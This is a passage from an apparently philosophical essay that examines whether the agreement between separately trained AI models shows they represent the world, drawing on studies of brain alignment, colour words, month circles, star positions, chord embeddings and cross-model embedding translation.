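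Difficulty also inflates these correlations. Most models will get a blurred photograph wrong, however independently they were trained, and an event nobody could foresee will push every forecaster's error in the same direction. Difficulty explains less when models choose the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

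### Brains as a more independent source

Brains look like better independent evidence than another language model, because they did not learn from a web corpus and engineers did not design them. Huh and colleagues cite the similarity between networks and brains to support their hypothesis, and suggest that both face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In 22 of the studies, researchers gave the same material to a model and to people in a scanner, then fitted a linear map to predict the brain's responses from the model's embeddings. They scored the match by the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

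The review concludes that the studies generally support the Platonic hypothesis, since larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better. But one of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and embedding size. Once they controlled for embedding size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A longer embedding gives the linear map more numbers to work with, which can improve the fit even if the model hasn't learned more. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, was enough to match brain activity nearly as well as possible, and that further gains in predicting text did not improve the match.

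Not all of the match is an artefact of this kind. Merlin and Toneva found that part of the match remained in the brain's language regions after they accounted for information about individual words and for the model's success at predicting the next word. But a fitted linear map, like a stitching layer, can succeed even if the model and the brain have different representational geometries.

The materials in these studies also limit what the match between brains and models can show. Participants listened to podcasts and *The Little Prince*, read *Harry Potter*, and watched films and clips from *Sherlock*, all of which people made for other people. If a brain and a model group the scenes of a story in the same way, the reason may be how the author organised the story.

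Language models pose a more basic problem because human brains produced the text they learned from, and Reichenbach's principle applies only when neither of the correlated things causes the other. A model's embeddings may match the activity in a reader's brain because the model learned from writers whose brains work much like the reader's.

Vision models avoid some of this difficulty, because a photograph records light as well as the photographer's choices. But Huh and colleagues note that engineers train networks on tasks that also shaped the evolution of human vision, such as detecting and classifying objects. They also cite Conwell and colleagues, who showed that training data strongly affect how well networks match brains.

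Comparisons with brains are most useful as evidence against the view that a structure is a product of engineering. If a structure appears in both a brain and a transformer, the transformer's design alone is unlikely to explain it. The comparisons are much weaker evidence against the view that the structure reflects a human perspective, because that perspective shapes the brain, the test materials and the training data.

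### Dependence through the world and through a shared source

When separately trained models agree, it can be hard to tell whether the agreement comes from the world or from a shared intermediate source, such as a web corpus. Models trained on the same corpus can differ in many ways and still provide only one body of evidence.

Suppose a corpus contains the gull structure with probability 0.96 if the structure is in the world and 0.32 if it isn't. A model trained on the corpus learns the structure with probability 15/16 if the corpus contains it, and never otherwise. A single model then shows the structure with probability 0.96 × 15/16 = 0.9 if it is in the world and 0.32 × 15/16 = 0.3 if it isn't, the same probabilities as before.

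Now train five models on this corpus, and suppose that their failures to learn the structure are independent. If all five show it, the likelihood ratio is

[0.96 × (15/16)⁵] / [0.32 × (15/16)⁵] = 3.

The terms for the individual models cancel, so five hundred models would also give a ratio of 3. Each model has its own chance of missing the structure, but their agreement is evidence about the corpus, and about the world only as far as the corpus is reliable.

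Agreement between modalities can provide stronger evidence. If a collection of photographs and a separate collection of text each have the probabilities above, and their errors are independent, the ratio rises to 3 × 3 = 9. This is a good reason to value agreement between vision and language models more than agreement among many language models. But the errors may share a cause. If people prefer both to photograph gulls by the sea and to write about them there, that preference could account for the structure in both collections, and the ratio could fall back towards 3.

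The calculation can also help in choosing which new models to add. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, notes that Bayesian accounts of robustness usually define diverse evidence in terms of probabilistic independence. Harris also examines the limits of an alternative from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, on which a new method adds evidence if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier results left open. Another transformer trained on the web would probably associate gulls with the sea whether that association came from where gulls live or from where people photograph them. A model trained on images from automatic cameras, placed at random across a region, could separate the two explanations, because it would associate gulls with the sea only if gulls were usually there.

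## Is the shared structure in the world or only in the training data?

Models may associate gulls with the sea because gulls live there or because people photograph them there. Premise 3 of the argument from convergence depends on the first kind of explanation. To tell the two apart, we need cases in which either the world or the data changes while the other stays the same.

If the statistics of the training data are enough to explain the agreement between models, changing those statistics should change the shared geometry, even though the world is the same. Models trained on collections that are misleading in the same way should also agree. If a structure in the world explains the agreement, the shared geometry should remain after a change in source (other writers or photographers), sensor (an infrared camera instead of an ordinary one) or sampling (scenes picked at random instead of scenes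 people chose).

The two explanations are compatible when the data accurately record the world. Suppose that gulls spend 80 per cent of their time by the sea and that 80 per cent of photographs of gulls show the sea. The models learn this figure from the photographs, which show the sea that often because of where gulls spend their time. But if gulls spend only half their time by the sea and 80 per cent of the photographs still show it, the models will all learn the same wrong figure because of the photographers' habits.

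Text differs from the world in similar ways. Food writers group tomatoes with carrots, while botanists group them with other fruits, so the words a model places closest to "tomato" depend on who wrote its training text. People also tend to leave out what everyone knows, which is called reporting bias.

### Green bananas

Most people agree that bananas are typically yellow, but *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books. Writers mention the colour of a banana mainly when it is unusual.

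Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 basic colours. They then tested 14 language models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families on sentences with the colour missing, such as "Most bananas are ...". The models' colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings, depending on the type of object, and of 0.63 with the colour counts from books. Models from three families matched the misleading book counts more closely than people's judgments, as the data explanation predicts.

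Paik and colleagues trained small classifiers to read object colours from the embeddings of several models, then tested them on new objects. The results correlated more strongly with the human ratings for CLIP, which had learned from images and captions (0.64), than for the text models GPT-2 (0.54) and RoBERTa (0.55). Some of what the text models had in common therefore came from the text they were trained on.

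Larger language models did better too. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same task to the largest models then available, including Google's PaLM. They tested each model with no examples in the prompt and with five solved examples:

| PaLM's size (parameters) | Human ratings, no examples | Book counts, no examples | Human ratings, five examples | Book counts, five examples |
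|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 62 billion | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The numbers are correlations between the model's colour rankings and each standard. With five examples, the largest model followed the human ratings more closely than the book counts. It also named the right colour for 81 per cent of the objects with a single typical colour, whereas choosing the most frequent colour in books is right for 44 per cent. But without examples, even the largest model followed the book counts more closely than the human ratings.

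Liu and colleagues conclude that very large language models can overcome some reporting bias, but the models could still have got all their information from text. The book counts cover only colour words that come directly before an object's name, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the typical colour. A recipe that says to wait if the bananas are "still green" also implies that green is a passing stage. The result is therefore evidence against one simple statistic as the source of the models' answers, but many other statistics remain possible. An experiment of this kind can disprove the claim that "the data" explain an agreement only if the claim specifies which statistic does so.

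Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. They also predict that models will become more accurate if the data are diverse and lose little information about the world. This condition is substantial, because more text of the same kind makes a model's estimate of the share of bananas that are green more precise but not more accurate.

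### What a colour space is about

A model could learn the colours of 521 objects without learning how the colours relate to one another. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied these relations in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* and found the modest match, mentioned earlier, between colour words and perceived colours. They placed 18 colour words in CIELAB, the colour space based on perceived differences. In a survey, 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and each word's position was the centre of the samples given that name.

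Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the models' embeddings to CIELAB. Huh and colleagues object that such a map distorts distances and easily overfits with so few words. An unrestricted linear map can send 18 linearly independent vectors to any positions, as with the four vectors earlier. A good fit is therefore informative only if the map also works for words the researchers did not use to fit it.

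Huh and colleagues avoided this problem in their own colour study by arranging the words in three dimensions according to the distances between their embeddings. They allowed only shifts, rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale when comparing the result with CIELAB, so the rough match they found between text, photographs and CIELAB doesn't depend on a fitted linear map. They also used neutral sentences such as "This color is red." instead of sentences that mention objects, because objects have typical colours.

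The target of this shared layout could be surface reflectance (the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength), human colour perception, or the way people use colour words.

Two surfaces with different reflectances can look identical under the same lamp because the human eye reduces the light at all visible wavelengths to the responses of three types of cone cell. Ordinary colour cameras also record three values per pixel, chosen to make pictures look right to people. The photographs in Huh and colleagues' study had already lost any difference between surfaces that the camera couldn't record.

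Their result still depends partly on the world. Most surfaces are larger than one pixel and change colour gradually, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours whatever the sensor. But which colours count as similar depends partly on the sensor. One test would be to repeat the pixel-counting procedure with images from a camera that has ten narrow channels, some of them in the ultraviolet. If this gave the CIELAB layout again, the layout would depend little on human vision. If it placed surfaces that look alike to people far apart, the original match would reflect human perception.

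Word use is harder to separate from perception. The words' positions in CIELAB came from how people applied them to samples, so the standard depends partly on usage. This adds to Williams's doubt about whether such a match shows that language models represent colours. Both studies use CIELAB as the standard, so neither can show that the target is reflectance rather than perception.

### A circle of months

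Researchers can say exactly which statistics produce some geometric patterns. Language models tend to arrange the months of the year in a circle, with December next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circle to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how many months apart they are, so January and February occur together about as much as November and December do.

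They prove their results for word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. With enough dimensions, the inner products of the embeddings approximately reproduce a table of normalised co-occurrences, much like the pointwise mutual information table in Huh and colleagues' derivation.

For example, suppose the table's entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for two seasons next to each other in the year and −1 for two opposite seasons. The arrows for spring and summer must then be at right angles, with autumn pointing opposite to spring and winter opposite to summer. The four arrows form a cross, and their tips lie on a circle in the order of the year. The model needs no calendar to arrive at this arrangement, because it is the only one with these inner products, apart from its rotations and reflections.

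For the twelve months, let C(d) be the table's entry for two months that are d months apart. The strength of a wave that repeats k times a year is

λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12),

where the sum runs over d from 0 to 11. For k from 1 to 5, if λₖ is positive, month m has two coordinates,

√(λₖ/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)).

The wave with k = 1 puts the months on a circle. The wave with k = 2 is usually weaker and bends the circle into the shape of a saddle.

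Real text is close to this ideal. Storan, Tolias and Miolane used 17 million words and word fragments from Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). The average for each interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the months' table. The predicted directions matched the actual ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

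Karkada and colleagues found the same patterns inside large language models, although their proofs don't cover such models. They explain other shapes in the same way. Historical years form an open curve because history doesn't repeat, and the main patterns among the 48 contiguous US states resemble those predicted from the distances between the states. Such statistics are enough to explain why separately trained language models agree about months, years and places.

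Karkada and colleagues then took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and removed every co-occurrence of one month with another. They computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the remaining data, and the months (excluding "May", which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained without the statistic that seemed to produce it, which looks like support for the world explanation.

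Their explanation is that the rest of the vocabulary also contains information about the seasons. They model the probability of word i at time of year t as

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where tᵢ is the time of year at which the word is most common and g is a curve that is highest at zero. "Ski" is most common in winter, so it occurs with "December" more than with "August", while "beach" does the reverse. After averaging over the year, how often any two words occur together relative to chance depends only on the gap between their peaks. The months can then get their places on the circle from the many other seasonal words, and removing 144 entries from a very large table makes little difference. In a smaller test, a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

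The circle therefore depends on many parts of the data at once, plausibly because the time of year affects where people go, what they eat and what they write about. In this case the world explains the statistics, which in turn explain the geometry, so premise 3 is well supported.

Other parts of the same geometry depend on who wrote the text. In Australia, the ski season runs through the middle of the year. A model trained only on Australian writing should still put the months in a circle, but it should put "ski" nearer to "July" than to "December".

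A circular arrangement also doesn't show whether the cycle comes from nature or convention. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle too, although the seven-day week is a human convention.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries and test it on music. They counted how often pairs of the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) occurred close together in 371 Bach chorales. Two operations leave these counts nearly unchanged. Transposition moves every note up or down by the same amount, and inversion mirrors the notes, which swaps major and minor chords. Averaging the counts over both operations reduces them to 19 independent numbers, which still account for 82 per cent of the variation.

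As the theory predicts, the chord embeddings contain the circle of fifths, in which C major sits between F major and G major. The average cosine between the predicted and actual chord directions was 0.98, compared with 0.91 in ChordBERT, a language model for chord sequences. The ChordBERT test is less independent, because Storan and colleagues estimated the chord statistics from the model's own embeddings.

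Shifting C major by a semitone gives C-sharp major or B major, but neither is next to C major on the circle of fifths. The geometry follows how Bach used chords rather than how close they are in pitch. His usage may still have an acoustic basis, since the frequencies of two notes a fifth apart are close to the simple ratio of 3 to 2. But a model trained on the chorales learns only as much about acoustics as Bach's practice reflects.

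Stars are a better test of the world explanation because people did not arrange them, and astronomers have measured their positions independently of any language model. Storan and colleagues re-examined work by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, who had found that large language models arrange the names of celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues' theory predicts a pattern if the rate at which two names occur together depends only on how far apart the objects are in the sky, and they found that pattern in five of the seven models.

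They also computed word embeddings from four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens in total. The cosine between an object's position in the embeddings and its true position in the sky averaged 0.55, with a median of 0.68. This is far from exact, but within the range they expected from so small a sample. Here the books' word statistics agree with large language models and, roughly, with measurements of the world.

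Storan and colleagues chose the books because they are guides to the stars. Such guides tell readers what is near a given star, so their word statistics are likely to reflect actual positions in the sky. A collection of horoscopes or myths might produce a different arrangement.

The sphere also records directions as seen from Earth and leaves out distances. Sirius and Adhara appear near each other in the sky, but Sirius is about nine light years away and Adhara is about 400. The sky would look different from near another star, so models trained on guidebooks written there would learn a different sphere. The structure that the models share is real, but it depends on the writers' location.

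### Common and rare words

Agreement between models also depends on the items used to test them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared large language models with text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into single vectors. The test items were common English words with known frequencies, and pairs of models shared more nearest neighbours for frequent words than for rarer ones.

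They attribute this result to sampling. A rare word appears in few sentences, so a model estimates its position poorly, and two models make different errors. If the noise in an embedding is proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, a word 100 times rarer has 10 times the noise. The measurements were consistent with this rate.

Rare birds are as real as common ones, so if models agree less about them, the reason is that less text is available about them. But we would expect this result whether the shared structure is in the world or only in the training data. With more text, models better estimate whatever the text reflects, whether that is the world or a distorted record of it. The finding does fit a simple explanation of convergence from Bangachev and colleagues, who suggest that stronger models usually learn from larger or better-filtered collections, so their embeddings contain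 less noise and agree more.

Bangachev and colleagues also propose what the models agree on once the noise is gone. In their model, the embedding of an item X is

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes X has. For a gull, Z might have ones for "bird", "white" and "coastal". M gives each attribute a weight, A assigns each attribute a direction in the network's space, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each network has its own A and M, but all networks share Z.

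This would explain why models agree about neighbours more than about distances. If the noise is low and the attributes have nearly perpendicular directions, two items are close roughly when they share enough attributes, and the attributes they share are the same for every network. The exact distances also depend on the weights, which differ between networks.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list. These sparse versions often agreed better across modalities than the original embeddings. The result supports the claim that networks share something like a list of attributes, but it doesn't show whether the attributes come from the world or from habits that photographers and writers share.

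### Simulated environments

A simulation offers more control, because the experimenter knows the true state of the environment at every moment and no one has to describe it in words. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. The five simulated environments included a maze, a block that the system has to push into place, and a rope.

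In each of Li and colleagues' world models, a fixed vision network turned each frame into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, learned to predict the embeddings of the next frame. All the predictors had the same design. The vision networks were four sizes of DINOv2, two other transformers (SigLIP and MAE), and ResNet, an older convolutional network. The world model based on the smallest DINOv2 was the most reliable at planning, so the researchers used it as a reference and measured how many nearest neighbours the other predictors shared with its predictor as training went on.

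The predictors based on SigLIP and MAE moved clearly closer to the reference in most environments. Those based on the larger DINOv2 networks started close to it and moved a little closer. The one based on ResNet stayed far from it in all five environments, and this pattern held when Li and colleagues used SigLIP or MAE as the reference.

Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors simply got their similarity from the vision networks. Early in training, the predictors' internal states usually agreed with each other less than the vision networks' embeddings did, but this agreement often rose by the tenth pass through the data. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks over the same period, so learning to predict the environment seems to have produced some new agreement.

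But ResNet's predictor learned from the same environments and data as the others, so a shared world and shared data were not enough to produce agreement. The design of the vision network also mattered. Poor performance doesn't fully explain the difference either. In the maze, the ResNet-based model reached its goal in 76 per cent of trials. The models based on the three larger DINOv2 networks were the closest to the reference but reached the goal slightly less often (72 to 74 per cent).

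These scores measure agreement between models. Success at planning is indirect evidence that a model represents the true state, since it could hardly steer a ball through a maze without some information about the ball's position. A more direct test would compare each model's geometry with the distances between the simulator's states. Another useful test would train one model on random movements and another only on efficient routes. If both learned the same geometry, the agreement would be hard to attribute to how the data were sampled.

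Even when the true state is known, the experimenter has to decide how to measure distances between states. Suppose positions A and B in a maze are 1 centimetre apart on opposite sides of a wall, and the shortest route between them is 9 centimetres. Position C is 3 centimetres from A along an open corridor. B is nearest to A in a straight line, but C is nearest for a ball rolling through the maze. Two models that learn which positions can follow which might both place A closer to C than to B. They would then agree with each other and with the travel distances between the true states, but not with the straight-line distances.

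## Can shared structure single out one target among isomorphic ones?

According to Premise 4 of the argument from convergence, if a structure in the world explains why separately trained models share a geometry, then the models' representations are about that structure. But different domains can have the same structure, as the four towns and the four greys do. If two candidate targets are isomorphic, comparing more models can't show which of them the models represent.

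### Why more models cannot break a tie

Let M be a model's internal states, with the relation R among them. Let T be a candidate target with the relation S, and T′ a rival with the relation S′. Because T and T′ are isomorphic, there is a one-to-one mapping h from T to T′ such that S(x, y) holds exactly when S′(h(x), h(y)) holds. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that f matches the model's states with T and preserves the structure. Then R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.
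2. By the definition of h, S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when S′(h(f(a)), h(f(b))) holds.
3. So R(a, b) holds exactly when S′(h(f(a)), h(f(b))) holds. Applying f and then h therefore matches the states with T′ and preserves the structure equally well.

For example, if f sends s1 to Ashby and h sends Ashby to the lightest grey, then s1 fits the lightest grey as well as it fits Ashby. Running h backwards turns any good match with the greys into a good match with the towns, so the two domains have equally many good matches.

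The same reasoning applies to numerical scores. If h preserves distances, the table of distances for T′ is the table for T with different labels, so CKA, neighbour overlap and any other score that depends only on these tables will be the same for both. An imperfect match with T therefore has a counterpart in T′ with the same score.

Adding more models doesn't single out T. If each model has its own map to T, following that map with h gives an equally good map to T′. Agreement between the models doesn't distinguish T from T′ either, because two states in different models map to the same town exactly when they map to the same grey.

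In the earlier calculation, evidence from five independent models multiplied the odds that a structure was in the world, rather than absent, by 243. Here the structure is present under both hypotheses, which differ only in which domain the models represent. If the probability that a model learns some geometry depends only on the structure of its target, that probability is the same for T and T′, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The product of such ratios is also 1 for any number of models, so someone who initially thought the towns were twice as likely as the greys should still think so.

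The probabilities could differ if we knew, for instance, that the models had learned from road maps, but that would be information about their training, not their geometry.

### The world, its images and its texts

Huh and colleagues' derivation contains a tie of this kind. It assumes that each event has exactly one image and one text, so all three domains have the same table of pointwise mutual information. Pairing each event with its image, or each image with its text, is therefore an isomorphism.

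The assumption that makes the learners agree therefore also makes the world and the data structurally indistinguishable. When the assumption fails, structure can sometimes distinguish the two. For example, if the text uses "seaside" for both gulls and waves, it has three items where the world has four, and an image learner's geometry fits the world better than it fits the text. But in this case the world and the text can be distinguished because the image learner and the text learner no longer fully agree.

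Even then, the photographs fit what the learner has learned as well as the world does. In the idealised derivation, a learner reproduces the table of its own training data, so no other domain can fit it better than those data do. Real learners have finite samples, and one that smooths out sampling accidents could match the world slightly better than its sample does. Smoothing would not correct a bias throughout the collection, such as photographing gulls mainly by the sea.

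Lee's *The Structuralist Approach to Underdetermination* describes a different response for cases in which two theories share a structure and no evidence could favor one over the other. It treats their disagreement as merely apparent, so there is nothing left to decide. Lee's examples include Paul Benacerraf's argument about numbers. Zermelo's construction defines the number 2 as the set whose only member is 1, while von Neumann's defines it as the set containing 0 and 1. Both constructions give the same arithmetic, so a structuralist concludes that arithmetic is about the structure they share.

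Lee adds that the shared structure must capture the gist of the subject. It plausibly does in arithmetic, where nobody needs to know what the members of 2 are. It doesn't for gulls, because the shared table leaves out both that a gull has wings and that the word "gull" has four letters. The strategy is therefore enough for someone who claims only that models share a statistical structure, but not for someone who claims that they represent gulls rather than the word "gull".

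### The reply from irregular structure

A defender of the argument from convergence can reply that the proof applies only if an isomorphic rival exists. Small, regular structures such as a row of four have many rivals, but large, irregular ones may have none worth considering.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose we decide at random whether to link each pair of items in a collection. Four items form 6 pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of links. Twelve of these are rows, so a random pattern has a 19 per cent chance of matching our row of four. Ten items form 45 pairs and have about 35 trillion possible patterns. At most 10! (about 3.6 million) of these have the same shape as any given pattern, so the chance of a match is at most about one in ten million. With twenty items, it is below one in 10³⁸.

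A geometry of a thousand concepts is even more distinctive, so a chance match like the one between a frog's brain and some asteroids is too unlikely to take seriously. Irregularity also determines which item corresponds to which state, as the uneven gaps between the towns did.

Unlike random patterns, many real domains share simple shapes such as rows, trees and circles. The months of the year form a circle of twelve, and so do the hours on a clock. Anyone can also make an artificial rival to any target by copying its relations onto arbitrary objects, much as Newman did. The defender must exclude such rivals on other grounds, for example that their relations are not natural.

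It is harder to single out one target when the rivals match because one is a record of the other. Every accurate chart of a rugged coast has the same extremely irregular outline as the coast itself. If a ship's computer also contains that outline, we can be confident that it is connected with this coast and not some other, but the outline alone doesn't show whether the computer represents the coast or the chart from which someone entered the data. Most of the alternatives to the world in premise 4 are of this kind. Patterns of word use, the values a camera records and people's beliefs about gulls all share the world's irregularities because they derive from it.

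Convergence can still narrow down which internal relation counts. The four arrows from earlier were ordered s1, s2, s3, s4 by direction and s2, s4, s1, s3 by length. If a hundred other networks have the same angles between their arrows but different lengths, the lengths are probably accidents of training. We can then set aside domains that match only the order by length. This leaves fewer candidates, but the towns, the greys and the words all remain because they match the order by direction.

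### When the match is only approximate

Real models never match a target exactly, which makes convergence more useful than it would be if they did. Suppose the gaps between the towns are 10, 20 and 5, while the gaps between the greys are 10, 20 and 6, so the two domains are no longer isomorphic with respect to distance. Five models all have first gaps of 10 and 20, and their last gaps are 4.6, 5.3, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.6. The model with 5.6 fits the greys better, but the average is 5.1, which fits the towns better. If the models' errors are independent and tend to cancel out, adding models helps identify the better fit.

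But training can also distort distances systematically, as the two contrastive objectives did with the gull and the lorry. Suppose that a training method stretches short gaps by a fifth. Models that learned the layout of the towns would then have an average last gap of 6, which matches the greys exactly. Adding more of these models would make the average more precise, but it would still match the wrong target. The more similar two candidate targets are in structure, the smaller the distortion that can reverse the result.

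If the models agree only on which items are neighbours, their shared structure again can't distinguish the two domains, because gaps of 10, 20 and 5 give the same neighbours as gaps of 10, 20 and 6. This matters because the evidence that models agree about broad neighbourhoods is stronger than the evidence that they agree about distances.

It also limits the reply from irregular structure, which can rely only on irregularities that the models share. Two networks might each arrange twelve items in a complicated way but agree only that the items fall into three groups of four. That shared structure is so regular that it fits any domain with three groups of four, and (4!)³ × 3! = 82,944 assignments of states to items preserve it. Something similar may be true of vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap among the ten nearest neighbours almost disappears in a collection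 of 15 million items, which suggests that much of the shared structure consists of broad categories. Even with many items, the structure that two models share may not be distinctive.

### Matching words without a dictionary

Researchers can test how distinctive a shared structure is by hiding which items correspond and trying to recover the pairs from the two geometries. Some of the earliest work of this kind was on translation. If English and Spanish words had the same pattern of similarities, a program could build a dictionary by finding the pairing that makes the two patterns match.

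Unsupervised bilingual dictionary induction requires the two languages' word graphs to be approximately isomorphic. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) found that in general they are not. Success depended heavily on the language pair, on how comparable the two collections of text were, and on the embedding algorithm's settings. According to *GRI* (2023), the assumption restricts such methods to closely related languages and similar kinds of text.

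Speakers of distant languages live in the same world, so these failures suggest that the geometry of word embeddings depends partly on the language and on what people write in it. The failures aren't conclusive, because languages also divide their vocabulary differently. For example, if a language has dozens of forms for each verb, the program has a different list of items to match.

Languages do seem to share a coarser structure. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) compared nearest-neighbour graphs for the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, using the graphs' eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise how a graph's points are connected. Isomorphic graphs always have the same eigenvalues, but graphs with the same eigenvalues are not always isomorphic. The graphs became more alike when the embeddings had fewer dimensions,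 which helped the matching program succeed.

### Matching concepts across modalities

Roads and Love extended the idea from languages to the senses in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019). They compared systems of concepts derived from text, images and audio, and found a strong signal that a learner could use to align them without being told which concepts correspond. The signal was weak when there were very few concepts, as we would expect if small structures have many competing alignments. Adding audio to text and images made the signal stronger. A third system helps with pairing because a wrong assignment that fits two systems is unlikely to fit all three. But a third system doesn't help a learner choose between a concept's possible targets, since the proof holds for any number of systems.

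Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this kind of matching on more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. For each class of object, such as "cat" or "airplane", they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many images and a language model's embeddings of several phrases. They then searched for the assignment π of image classes to words that minimised the total mismatch in distances,

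Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ(i)π(j))²,

where X holds the distances between the image classes and Y the distances between the words.

With ten classes there are about 3.6 million possible assignments, few enough to check them all. Most pairs of models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 when paired with one language model, and 100 per cent on CINIC-10, which has the same classes, when paired with another. Training method seemed to matter more than model size, so these results don't clearly support the claim that matching improves with scale.

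Distances carried some useful information beyond neighbours. In one comparison, matching by distances was right for 69.5 per cent of the classes in CIFAR-10 and 79 per cent in CINIC-10, compared with 59 and 70 per cent for matching by neighbours alone.

An assignment can preserve much of the structure and still be mostly wrong. In a comparison of search methods on CIFAR-10, the best assignment had a mismatch of 0.32 and paired every class correctly. A faster method found assignments that came close, with an average mismatch of 0.55 compared with 1.81 for random assignments, but they paired only 38 per cent of the classes correctly.

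In a more lenient test on larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the known pairs to choose sets of classes whose similarities already matched well, then hid the pairs and tried to recover them. They often succeeded with fewer than 40 classes, but accuracy fell as the sets grew. Because the sets were chosen this way, the results show that some sets of classes have distinctive shared structures, but not that an arbitrary set does.

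Even the tests with ten classes relied on information from people. Besides the shared choice of classes, human labels determined which images went into each average. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, a program grouped the images without using their labels, and the groups were then matched with the ten class names, with a best accuracy of 51 per cent. This matching didn't use the labels, but people had still chosen the ten categories.

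Some of the shared structure may already be in the images rather than learned. Schnaus and colleagues found that similarity to the language model fell steadily as they shuffled the pairs, even when the images went through an untrained network with random settings. It also fell when they used the raw pixel values. They attribute this to related things often appearing in similar-looking photographs, such as animals against green landscapes. The trained networks had higher similarity overall, so training did add some shared structure.

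### Translating between unknown embeddings

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe vec2vec, a system that learned to translate one text model's embeddings into another's. It trained on a million passages embedded by each model, with no passage in common. This task is harder than those in earlier experiments, where each item on one side usually had a counterpart on the other.

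The system converts an embedding from model A into a shared space and then into model B's space. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. This makes the translations resemble real embeddings as a group, but individual texts might still end up in the wrong places. The training therefore also penalises the translator if an embedding changes after being translated to B's space and back, or if translation changes the similarities between pairs of embeddings. When Jha and colleagues removed the penalty for changed similarities, accuracy for one pair of models dropped from 91 per cent to zero.

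They tested the system by translating a text's embedding from A and checking whether the nearest of B's embeddings was the one for the same text. The table shows how often this succeeded. The first three rows cover only pairs of text models built on different base networks.

| Test | Candidates | Correct nearest embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers like those used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
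| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| From a text model to CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text model | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Random guessing among 8,192 candidates would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time, so the best results are among the strongest evidence that models can share a distinctive structure. These tests used CLIP's text embeddings, so the CLIP results are less relevant to agreement between vision and language than they may seem.

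The experiment also had favourable conditions. Both models received English text, with training passages from the same collection. Jha and colleagues state their version of the Platonic hypothesis only for models with the same modality and training objective. They also report the best of several training runs. When they repeated the training fifteen times for an unrelated pair of models, only three runs reached 80 per cent accuracy. The method also needed a lot of data. When the number of embeddings from one of the models was cut from a million to 10,000, accuracy was about 1 per cent, though it was 81 per cent with 50,000.

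Jha and colleagues extracted information about diseases from the embeddings of medical records without access to the model that produced them. They translated the embeddings into model B's space and compared them with B's embeddings of disease names. They therefore relied not only on the geometry but also on B's encoder, which turns any text into an embedding, to connect the vectors to words.

All these experiments match items between two domains that the researchers had already chosen. A successful match might pair an image model's gull state with a language model's "gull" state, but leave open whether those states represent gulls, photographs of gulls or the use of the word "gull". Composing the match with the appropriate map gives an equally good fit for each of these domains, as in the proof.

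### Correspondences inherited through text

Williams's doubt about colour words has the same form as the proof. One structure-preserving map takes a model's states to the statistics of colour words, and another takes those statistics to the colours. Composing the two maps matches the states with the colours, even if the model uses only the word statistics.

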